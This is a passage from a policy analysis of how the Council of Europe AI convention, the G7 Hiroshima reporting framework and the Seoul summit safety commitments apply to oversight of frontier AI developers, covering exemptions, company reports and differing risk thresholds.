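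If the United States stays out of the convention, as it has so far, Article 16 doesn't require the company to do anything. The company still has to assess and document the danger under California's SB 53. If it sells the model in Europe, the AI Act applies as well. Neither law depends on the convention. The federal government could ask to see the full test results, but the company could refuse.

If the United States joined the convention but Congress passed no new law, the federal government would owe the other parties a system for assessing and documenting risks. It would probably tell them that it already had one, made up of SB 53, the voluntary testing agreements and general consumer-protection law. The company's legal position would hardly change. If it refused to give the government its test results, no official could fine it for breaching Article 16, and a citizen who sued under the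 convention would very likely lose. Under *Medellín*, the president could not order the company to comply based on the treaty alone.

The president could still use powers that Congress had already granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand test results, and a president who wanted to honour the convention could do the same, though a successor could revoke the order. Joining would also make the federal campaign against state laws more awkward, because a government that cited SB 53 as proof of its compliance would find it harder to explain why it was asking Congress to override it. But the convention does not protect SB 53, and the government could cite something else.

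The company's duties change if the United States joins and Congress legislates. A statute could require every large developer to assess specified risks, keep the evidence and send it to a federal agency before release. The agency could demand missing documents and impose a fine, and a court could enforce both. The statute alone would make these duties binding, and Congress could pass it without a treaty because it already has broad power over interstate commerce. The FRONTIER Act would create comparable duties and doesn't depend on the convention. If the federal statute also displaced California's SB 53, the gain in oversight would be only the difference between the federal duties and California's.

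The treaty would also do little to stop a later Congress from repealing the statute. When a treaty and a statute conflict, American courts apply the more recent one, so the repeal would take effect in domestic law. The United States might then breach the convention, but the company could drop its risk-assessment procedure without breaking federal law.

### The circularity argument

Critics can turn this example into a general objection. If a government has stopped using its laws, regulators and courts to restrain AI developers, a treaty still relies on that government to restrain them. A government that wants to do so can act without a treaty, while one that doesn't will stay out, or will join and declare that its existing measures are enough. When the treaty was signed, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported a related complaint from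 commentators that it lacked enforcement mechanisms and created loopholes.

The objection leaves out changes of government. A treaty binds the state, so a government that favours oversight can ratify it and leave the duty to successors who do not. If the convention had been in force for the United States in January 2025, the Trump administration would have had to argue that the remaining American measures were sufficient, or withdraw. But withdrawing is easy, since a party needs to give only about three months' notice and American presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. Repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. An American government that wanted to bind its successors would therefore do better with an ordinary law than with this treaty.

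Courts can also use a treaty to interpret national law. Since the *Charming Betsy* case of 1804, American judges have followed a rule that they should not read an act of Congress as violating international law if another reading is possible. Suppose Congress told an agency to prevent "unreasonable" risks from AI without defining the word. The agency could argue that releasing a model without documenting its dangers was unreasonable, and cite the convention in support. But the rule applies only to ambiguous statutes, so it cannot help where Congress has passed no law. Some also doubt that the rule covers treaties that are not self-executing. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in 2010 that it should not.

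This reply is stronger in Europe. Treaties that the EU has concluded bind its institutions and rank above ordinary EU legislation. Once the convention is in force, judges should read the AI Act consistently with it as far as the wording allows. A developer that wanted a narrow reading of its duty to assess risks would then have to reconcile that reading with Article 16. Judges are much less likely to strike down a future amendment that weakens the Act, because the convention's terms are so general that many different laws would satisfy them.

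Other parties could also object to a retreat. Under a treaty, a Norwegian minister who complains about American AI policy can allege a breach and expect an answer, rather than just comment on another country's internal affairs. But the convention leaves parties to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and it creates no court that could hear a case without the accused state's agreement. The complaining state would also have to show that whatever measures remained were inadequate, which is difficult because the text is flexible. Public criticism from allies may still embarrass a government that values its reputation with them, but it does not give anyone access to a model.

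Switzerland is the best evidence that a treaty can lead a willing government to build national oversight it lacked. It has no general AI law, but it is drafting rules on transparency, supervision and risk assessment because it has decided to join the convention. However, Switzerland was not reversing an earlier retreat from AI regulation, and it has no authority over the main American developers. None of the three governments that have withdrawn or delayed AI rules, or dropped plans for them, has yet restored one in order to ratify the convention.

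## Exemptions, options and reservations in the Council of Europe convention

A state that ratifies the convention still decides much of what the convention requires of it. It chooses how far the duties extend to private companies, and it may exclude AI work that protects national security. The convention also exempts most research on unreleased systems, although some of the dangers of frontier models arise before release.

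### What the convention asks for

The treaty sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and "safe innovation", which means letting developers test systems under official supervision. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the convention creates no new human rights. Parties must ensure that existing rights, such as privacy and a fair trial, remain protected when someone uses AI.

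Suppose a welfare office relies on an AI system to stop a woman's benefits. Under Article 14, the state must ensure that she can get enough information about the system to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which might include review by a human official. Both articles apply only where a system significantly affects human rights, and each party judges for itself which systems do.

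Article 16, on managing risks, comes closest to frontier oversight. A party's measures must take account of how severe and likely a harm is, and must continue throughout the system's life. The explanatory report suggests that testing could include giving independent auditors access to a system, but doesn't require it. Parties must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but they can meet this duty without imposing either.

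Article 16 fits a system for ranking job applicants better than it fits a frontier model. It requires parties to consider a system's "context and intended use", but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and many of the worst outcomes would come from uses that its developer forbids. Because the article also covers "potential impacts", a party could apply it to severe risks, such as a model escaping human control, but the article does not require this.

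| Function | What a party must provide | What the convention does not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Documentation of risks; relevant information for authorised bodies | What a frontier developer must hand over, and when |
| Testing models | Testing before first use and after significant changes, "where appropriate" | Government access to models |
| Setting standards | Measures that carry out general principles | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
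| Stopping or penalising | An oversight body with the "necessary powers"; an assessment of whether to ban certain uses | A power to block a release or impose a fine |
| Responding to incidents | Monitoring, and measures to deal with harmful effects | Incident reports or deadlines |
| Giving remedies to people harmed | Effective remedies for human-rights violations; a way to complain | Remedies for other kinds of harm |

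The convention is most detailed on remedies. But the United States, the EU and Britain never had a frontier-specific right to a remedy, so their retreat from oversight left a larger gap elsewhere.

The Council of Europe worked with Britain's Alan Turing Institute to develop HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing risk. States can use it without joining the convention.

### Article 3 and private companies

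Article 3 divides AI activities by who carries them out. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. If a tax office hires a company to run an AI system that selects people for audits, the convention covers the company's work under that contract.

Frontier developers mostly sell to the public and to other businesses on their own account. For these activities, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

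The other measures may be voluntary, although the explanatory report says the drafters expected parties that chose them to develop their approach over time. A party may also amend its declaration at any time, so a new government could move from applying the full obligations to taking other measures without withdrawing from the convention.

The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds it hard to distinguish applying the full obligations from taking other measures, because a party that applies the obligations still has wide freedom in how it does so. The two options probably differ somewhat. A party that has promised full application can be asked what it has done about each obligation, such as the duty to provide a way to complain, whereas one that has promised other measures can answer in general terms that it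 is addressing the risks.

### Who pressed for the choice

The first public draft, from June 2022, would have covered activities by both public and private actors. It referred directly to AI providers and users and gave individuals specific rights, including access to records and human review. The July 2023 draft contained none of this. Stoyanova could not document which governments brought about the change, because the negotiators' positions are confidential.

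The best account of those positions is *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on seven interviews with negotiators, other participants and an AI expert. The United States made clear from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public authorities and their contractors. The Biden administration had legal authority over federal agencies' use of AI, but Congress had not decided how to regulate private companies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default but allow states to exempt them.

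The talks reached a stalemate in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the convention applied to private companies. The final compromise let governments choose how to treat private companies, but the Commission secured a requirement that they declare their choice. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, complained that this kind of compromise came too late for meaningful debate. Her *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024) recounts that a drafting group open only to potential parties settled the scope at the very last stages.

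Hoxtell describes the result as an "opt-in" for companies, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* calls the second option an "opt-out". Neither term quite fits, because a party must address the risks that private companies create but need not impose the convention's specific duties on them.

Companies had little reason to worry about the convention. American companies expected no new regulation from it, and European ones already faced the AI Act. Hoxtell found that company representatives attended far fewer plenary meetings after the July 2023 draft.

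### The Norwegian, EU and Ukrainian declarations

By October 2026, only three of the 21 signatories had declared how they would treat private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

Norway promised full application without tying it to any particular law. Ukraine chose other measures and said only that they would be consistent with the convention's object and purpose.

The EU also promised to apply the principles and obligations, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act. Other EU laws may also help apply them. The EU's declaration covers private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there, so it includes American developers that sell their systems in the EU.

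The EU offered the AI Act as its way of complying with the convention, so when it amends the Act, it also changes what it does under the convention. It doesn't have to file a new declaration or consult the other parties. If the convention had been in force in 2026, the delay to the Act's high-risk rules would also have delayed the protection the EU had offered under it. A future amendment that narrowed the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models would likewise reduce that protection, and would matter more for frontier AI.

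The declaration's wording suggests that weakening the Act would not reduce the EU's underlying obligation. The EU promised to apply the convention's obligations and named the Act as the means. If it repealed the Act's rules for general-purpose models without replacing them, it would still owe the other parties some way of assessing the risks from those models.

The convention's object and purpose, which is to keep AI activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", limits what a party may change. A party would almost certainly exceed that limit if it stopped addressing the risks from private companies, but probably not if it only raised the size at which a company becomes subject to a duty. Many possible amendments fall between these cases, and other parties could only discuss them and make non-binding recommendations.

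Article 3 also forbids a party to use its choice to limit its existing human-rights obligations. This limit is firmer for members of the Council of Europe because they are all parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which can require a state to protect people from private companies. Individuals can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights, but they could do so without the AI convention.

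### A model used by a military

The convention does not cover matters of national defence. A party is "not required" to apply it to activities that protect national security, but may do so. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law.

Suppose a developer sells the same model to the public, to an army that uses it to select targets, and to an intelligence agency that uses it to search intercepted messages. The convention doesn't cover the army's use, and the state can choose whether to apply it to the agency's. Sales to the public are still covered, because the exemptions depend on the activity, not the model. The explanatory report says that a dual-use system stays within the convention to the extent that its intended purposes are unrelated to national security. The security exemption can also cover work by a private company, so the developer could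 lawfully exclude a special version for the agency from any risk assessment under the convention.

This exemption could become important in the United States, where officials increasingly treat frontier AI as a security matter. If the United States joined, its government could argue that the convention did not apply to the National Security Agency's evaluations of cyber capabilities. The government would find it harder to argue that a company's ordinary commercial release was a national-security activity just because the model was powerful.

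Hoxtell's interviewees recalled that American officials argued against exempting national security, partly because governments that disregard human rights would find it harder to join a convention that covered it. The European Commission had no mandate from EU member states to negotiate on security, which they regard as their own responsibility. The Parliamentary Assembly's legal committee proposed a compromise that would have let states restrict the convention only where security or defence made it necessary, but the final text does not include it.

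### A model still in training

The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A company that spends four months training a model on its own servers, with no outside users, would normally be exempt from the convention. The reporting duty Biden imposed covered training plans and security. Ratifying the convention would not restore that duty to report during training, even if the United States applied every obligation to private companies.

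The explanatory report says that once a company makes a model available, the system should in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to" its design and development. A careful developer would therefore keep records from the start. Those records would help officials later find out how the company assessed the risks, but they wouldn't help if someone stole the weights before release.

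The exception for risky testing could bring some unreleased models back within the convention. A test in which a model breaks into another organisation's systems, as happened before the White House accord, arguably has the potential to interfere with people's rights. However, a company may discover that potential only after the test has gone wrong.

The text also doesn't specify whether a model is "available for use" when only the developer's employees can use it. A regulator could argue it is, since people are using it for real work. The company could counter that "made available" means released to customers. The FRONTIER Act avoids this uncertainty by expressly allowing the government to suspend a model's internal use.

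Despite the research exemption, parties must still, "as appropriate", exchange useful information with each other about significant risks, including those that arise in research. But a government can share only what it knows, and the convention does not require developers to tell it about a model in training.

### Reservations and the federal clause

The convention allows only one reservation, and only federal states can use it. Governments had less need for reservations because Article 3 already lets them choose how to treat private companies.

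The Norwegian, EU and Ukrainian statements on private actors are declarations that select an option the convention offers to every party. They are not reservations, although the Dutch government's treaty log, Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, records the EU and Ukrainian statements under a heading that means "reservation added". Under the Vienna Convention, a statement's effect determines whether it is a reservation, whatever the statement is called. If a state "declared" that it would do nothing about private companies, it would be making a reservation that the AI convention forbids.

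Ukraine also declared that the convention will not apply to its territory under Russian occupation. A separate clause allows a state to specify the territory where the convention applies.

The permitted reservation lets countries that divide power between a central government and states or provinces limit their obligations to fit that constitutional division, although the convention always applies to the central government. Where a matter belongs to the states or provinces and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government must inform them of the relevant provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

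The United States could use this reservation for AI in state courts, local police forces and public schools. Congress cannot order state legislatures to pass laws, so the federal government could not guarantee that all 50 states would comply. The United States made a similar reservation when it ratified the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention in 2006.

The federalism reservation would be a weak justification for not regulating frontier developers. Congress can regulate those companies itself, and according to the explanatory report, any variation must rest on the constitution or similar fundamental principles.

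Using the clause would also be awkward for the current administration, which has campaigned against state AI laws but would have to encourage states to carry out the convention in areas under their jurisdiction.

### Whether flexibility won more participants

Critics objected to the exemptions before the text was final. In March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024), an EU watchdog that joined the talks as part of the EU delegation, warned that the draft could prove "a missed opportunity". The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch feared a "blank check for Big Tech". After governments approved the text, ECNL, a civil-society organisation that had followed the talks, criticised the security exemption, the different standards for public and private bodies, and language so imprecise that it might be hard to enforce (*Council of Europe AI Convention adopted*, 2024).

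Ævarsdóttir's committee called the treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to hold companies to the full obligations. It also proposed protecting whistleblowers and giving oversight bodies investigative powers, but the final convention includes neither proposal.

Stoyanova is less pessimistic. She argues that human-rights law can give abstract obligations content, so they are not necessarily weak. This is plausible in Europe, where a human-rights court already develops that law through individual cases, but less persuasive for the United States, which is outside the court's jurisdiction.

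The drafters replied that a stricter convention would have attracted fewer countries. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that the rules had to be binding but leave states room to adapt them to their own legal systems. Hoxtell reports that many EU governments accepted this argument. They could be flexible because the AI Act would protect people in Europe whatever the convention's terms.

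The signatures partly support the drafters. All five governments that had threatened to stay out signed, the United States, Britain and Israel on the first day and Canada and Japan in February 2025. Without the compromise, the convention might have had no signatory with a leading frontier developer. Even so, six of the 11 states from outside the Council of Europe that helped to negotiate the flexible text had not signed by October 2026: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

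None of the five governments that demanded the flexible terms has so far ratified the convention or declared how it will treat private companies. The only party to ratify is the EU, which had wanted stronger coverage of companies and already had a law that met the convention's obligations. Ukraine, the only state to have chosen other measures, is not among the governments reported to have pressed for that choice.

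The change of government in Washington would probably have stopped American ratification whatever the text said. It is also still early, as the United States took almost five years to become a party to the cybercrime convention. That convention gives reason to doubt that countries join only when the duties are vague. It requires parties to criminalise specific acts, such as breaking into a computer system, and dozens of countries have joined. But those duties target criminals, whereas strict AI duties would fall on companies that governments want to succeed.

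## Public reporting under the G7 Hiroshima process

Through its Hiroshima process, the G7 asks developers directly to follow a code of conduct and to report regularly and publicly on how they do so. This doesn't depend on ratification or national law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each filed two reports, so the scheme, unlike the convention, already reaches the main American developers. But the reports mostly describe company procedures in general terms, and nobody checks whether they are true.

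### From the code to a published report

G7 leaders agreed the Hiroshima code in October 2023. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, summarises the code's eleven actions. Under the code, developers should identify risks, watch for vulnerabilities after release, report publicly, share information, adopt risk-management policies and keep their systems secure. They should also make AI-generated content traceable, fund safety research, apply AI to global problems, support technical standards and put safeguards on the data they use.

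The code included no way for outsiders to tell who was following it, so in March 2024 G7 ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor it. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), and launched the final version in February 2025. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has seven sections, each linked to particular actions in the code. Its questions cover, for example, how a company tests a model before moving it beyond development and whether the company reports incidents publicly.

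Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a company that wants to take part answers every question, attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and submits them online. OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the report in full and later analyses the reports as a group. The company is supposed to file again within 12 months.

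The OECD's only penalty is to remove a company from its list of participants, which it may do if the company files late, ignores a request for more information, or acts in a way that contradicts its report. OECD staff don't verify reports, so they would probably learn of a contradiction only from a journalist or an employee. The annual deadline also seems flexible. OpenAI filed in April 2025 and its next report is scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, although the OECD was revising the questionnaire in the meantime.

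The scheme could not replace Biden's reporting requirement even if every developer took part. Companies treat much of the information that requirement covered as secret, and the OECD tells them to leave confidential and proprietary information out of their reports. The OECD can ask for supporting material that it will not publish, but the only penalty a company risks by refusing is being delisted.

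### Who has filed

The first round produced 25 reports, published between February and December 2025. The organizations that submitted them ranged from Microsoft to Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The OECD had published another 35 reports by the end of November 2026.

| Developer | First round (2025) | Second round (to 30 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Filed | Filed |
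| Amazon | Filed | Pledged to file, but had not |
| Cohere (Canada) | Did not file | Filed |
| Mistral (France) | Did not file | Pledged to file, but had not |
| Meta, xAI | Did not file | Did not file |

No Chinese developer has filed a report. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough independent study of the first round, notes that eligibility depends on a country's ties to the OECD and its AI principles. This excludes companies in 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates. Even among the 17 eligible organisations that advised on the questionnaire's design, fewer than half had filed by late 2025.

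### What the first reports contained

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, covers 20 of the 25 reports, because the other five, including Amazon's, arrived later. Its *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. Developers of highly capable models reported thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger companies had more advanced methods for evaluating risks to society as a whole. Many organisations used red-teaming. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Few had made much progress on watermarks or other ways of tracing AI-generated content.

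These findings describe what companies wrote about themselves. The OECD reports that developers have thresholds because the developers said so, and it did not test whether a threshold had ever delayed a release.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found the reports hard to compare, partly because organisations had described different things. Thirteen reports covered company-wide practices, one concentrated on specific models, and ten mixed the two. Several organisations marked questions "not applicable". TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology-services company, did so for whole sections because it did not deploy advanced AI systems.

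Most answers were also too general to check. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. The questionnaire encouraged this by asking whether an organisation did something without asking for details. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny have the staff to give more detail but may give less because they prefer to direct readers to documents they control.

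### The same question put to Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI filed their first reports on the same day in April 2025. The first question is how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers with a single sentence referring readers to the company's Transparency Hub. Most of its other answers also refer readers there.

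OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a long answer about how the company classifies and handles risk. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The company also classifies risks in general by their likelihood and their potential impact on users, the public and OpenAI itself. Someone who read only OpenAI's safety framework might not realise that the company also considers dangers such as help with biological attacks under this general system, which covers risks to its reputation too. However, the answer doesn't explain how capable a model must be to count as "High", so readers still need the safety framework for that.

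The answers on incidents are a little more informative. OpenAI says it logs significant incidents, looks for their root causes, records what it did to correct them and keeps the records for audits. System cards, which companies publish about individual models, do not usually cover such procedures. Anthropic again refers readers to its hub, but adds that it has signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

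Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a deadline for reporting an incident or says how many it has had. OpenAI makes legal disclosures "where required" and otherwise decides how much to reveal. Anthropic's safety policy was more specific about contact with government than its Hiroshima report was. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic promised in the policy to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection.

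The length of a company's report may not reflect how open the company is. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to an appendix by Bogen and colleagues. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for "industry-leading transparency", citing its published model specifications and system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models). Anthropic's hub may well contain more than OpenAI's 30 pages.

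A company can change the linked pages after it files its report. Most of Anthropic's answers cite the hub's *Voluntary Commitments* section, which now includes a framework for complying with SB 53, a law California had not yet passed when Anthropic filed. A reader who follows the links therefore can't be sure of seeing what Anthropic told the OECD in 2025.

### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it is meant to be simpler for small and medium-sized firms, and it separates organisations that develop models from those that build applications or only use AI. Each group can focus on the questions relevant to its role, which should reduce "not applicable" answers.

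*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies report on AI risks, describes other improvements. The form replaces open-ended questions with structured ones and covers AI agents and systemic risks, with indicative thresholds for the latter. But a company could still describe its risk-management process without naming any risk it faces or explaining how it deals with one.

The revision has attracted a wider range of filers. Nineteen of the 35 reports in the second round came from organisations that had not filed before. Ten came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had no filers in the first round. The French filers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Most of the newcomers are not frontier developers, so their reports add little to the oversight of frontier AI. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form, but fewer than half had published a report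 by the end of November.

Organisations had to file by 1 September 2026 to be included in the OECD's next analysis. The OECD published 31 of the new reports on 2 October, but the analysis had not appeared by early December. It will be the first chance to see whether the structured questions have made answers easier to compare. Even good answers may be out of date by the time they are published. Anthropic's and Google's latest reports are for the second quarter of 2026 but did not appear until October. California, by contrast, requires a report before each new frontier model is released.

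Political support for the process has become less visible. At their 2025 summit, G7 leaders promised to build on it in their AI adoption plan. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June 2026, held less than three weeks after the launch of version 2.0, did not mention the process. France had invited executives from Meta and Mistral to the summit, although neither company had filed a report. The OECD can run the scheme without a mention in summit texts, and 66 countries and regions belonged to the group supporting the process in March 2026. But the leaders missed an obvious opportunity to press Meta and Mistral to take part.

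### How publishing a report could change what a company does

A report changes a company's conduct only if someone can act on its contents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers give safety-critical information to governments and other developers, who would decide, with advice from independent experts, how to respond. Hiroshima reports are public, so companies leave out the most sensitive information. The reports' influence depends on whether customers, investors, regulators or competitors find the rest useful.

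Customers have a clear reason to read the reports. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could compare how they handle faults and write the better practice into its contract. But Bogen and colleagues found that organisations that use AI were largely unfamiliar with the scheme. About half of the people they surveyed had heard of it but did not know it in detail. Awareness is probably lower outside the survey, because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn and specialist mailing lists. They recommend that governments and large buyers count a good report in a supplier's favour when awarding contracts, but they give no example of a company that won or lost business because of its report.

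There is even less evidence that public reporting influences investors. In its summary, the OECD proposes linking the reports to the environmental and social standards that some investors already use, but it offers no evidence that a report has affected a developer's access to funding.

Regulators could use the reports to find good practices and to notice when a company tells them something different from what it reported. They might also treat a false statement as deception under consumer-protection law, although a vague answer is hard to prove false. So far, the law seems to influence the reports more than the reports influence the law. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) finds that companies emphasised EU legislation as a guide to how they govern AI.

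The best evidence is about how reporting affects companies internally. Several told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. They could also compare their practices with those of competitors. These are real benefits, but the evidence for them comes from organisations that chose to take part. None of their accounts shows that a company tested a model more thoroughly or delayed a release because of its report.

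Ranking the reports would put more competitive pressure on companies. Companies that file reports strongly object, because a ranking could punish a company for admitting a weakness and discourage others from taking part. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that files nothing exposes no weaknesses. But without some comparison, developers get little credit for careful work, and careless ones have little reason to improve.

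### Whether the scheme attracts only careful companies

Critics of voluntary reporting argue that it attracts companies that are already careful, while those that most need scrutiny stay away. The list of filers gives this some support. xAI and Meta have never filed, and Bullock found xAI's safety framework under California law cursory. The four frontier developers that filed twice already published a good deal about their models, so outsiders learned least from the scheme about the companies that were less open.

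However, filing a report is weak evidence that a company is careful. Bogen and colleagues found that some small firms used their reports partly as advertising, and a large company can meet the requirements with a page of links. The companies that did not file may also have had other reasons, such as the cost of another report or doubts about who would read it. The list does show that a frontier developer can ignore the scheme without any visible penalty.

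Supporters reply that a voluntary form can become a template for law. A legislature could base mandatory reports on questions that companies had already tried to answer, making it harder for developers to argue that compliance was impossible. In June 2025, the Center for AI and Digital Policy urged G7 leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. Version 2.0 of the form would be a better starting point than the original, because a specific question for model developers is easier to enforce than an open invitation to describe risk management.

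So far this is only a possibility. Neither the AI Act nor the American state laws require companies to use the OECD's form, and the OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework. Companies have done more to connect the regimes than legislators have. Anthropic's hub presents the same material as relevant to the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, next to the framework the company uses to comply with SB 53. If Congress displaced SB 53, Anthropic would still have the OECD's questionnaire to answer, but it could answer by linking to whatever it then chose to publish.

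## Safety pledges made at AI summits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies each promised to set limits on severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep within those limits. Biden's reporting order never required this. The promise covers developers in the United States, China, Europe and the Gulf, and it did not lapse when governments changed. But each company sets its own limits, judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite the promise.

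### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. According to *Leaked*, a Transformer article about a later summit's draft statement, the governments at Bletchley, including China's, declared that AI "poses significant risks" and mentioned both deliberate misuse and loss of control.

In Seoul six months later, ministers agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The UK government announced that they would decide together which capabilities made a model too dangerous without safeguards, and would discuss proposals before the next summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that China did not join the governments' declaration. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did join the companies' commitments.

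The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, had a different purpose. France named it the AI Action Summit, and "action" meant adopting AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* found no substantial safety commitments in the final declaration. The American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. China signed, but the United States and Britain declined, Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Vice-President JD Vance told the other leaders that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

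Fifty-seven states and international bodies signed the declaration. Three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, wrote in *Expert Comment* that its shift away from existential threats was welcome.

In February 2026 the United States joined the New Delhi summit declaration, which created no duties. President Macron returned to the subject of safety on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments and companies signed it, but the United States and China did not. The two countries had come together on severe risks at the Bletchley summit, but its declaration committed them to few specific actions.

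### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments required each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, sets out how the framework should work. The company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explains how it will stay below them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company follows a process it wrote in advance. "In the extreme", the company does not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold.

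Companies also promised to be open about these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share the details they withhold with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". For an American developer, this partly overlaps with the federal reporting duty that ended in January 2025, but the company now decides what is appropriate to share.

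The text leaves most of the difficult decisions to the companies. Thresholds should reflect input from home governments "as appropriate" and align with international agreements those governments have joined. The convention would count as such an agreement if the United States ratified it, but it contains no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company must also explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the commitments do not settle where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also faults them for not mentioning internal deployment, when a developer uses a model for its own work before releasing it.

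Companies have used this freedom to set quite different limits. The table shows how six companies defined a serious weapons risk in December 2025. It draws on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of published safety frameworks by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

| Developer | Threshold for biological and similar weapons |
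|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them |
| OpenAI | The model gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft | The model meaningfully helps an expert to develop a new threat, or a moderately skilled person to develop a known one |
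| Meta | Frontier AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario |
| Cohere | None; the framework concentrates on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs |

The same model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. OpenAI compares its models with a fixed set of 2021 tools, so dangerous help counts even if every chatbot now offers it. A company using Meta's wording could argue that help available elsewhere does not count, and its threshold would then rise as other models improved. xAI's framework is looser still, because it describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

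Shared thresholds set by governments would have reduced these differences. Ministers had aimed to prepare proposals before the Paris summit, but neither the declaration adopted there nor the Paris Call 21 months later included any.

### Who published a framework, and what was in it

Four more companies joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. The news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the Paris summit programme left out any follow-up on the frameworks companies had promised. MLex reported that speakers at the summit, including one from Cohere, described companies' responses to voluntary commitments as patchy.

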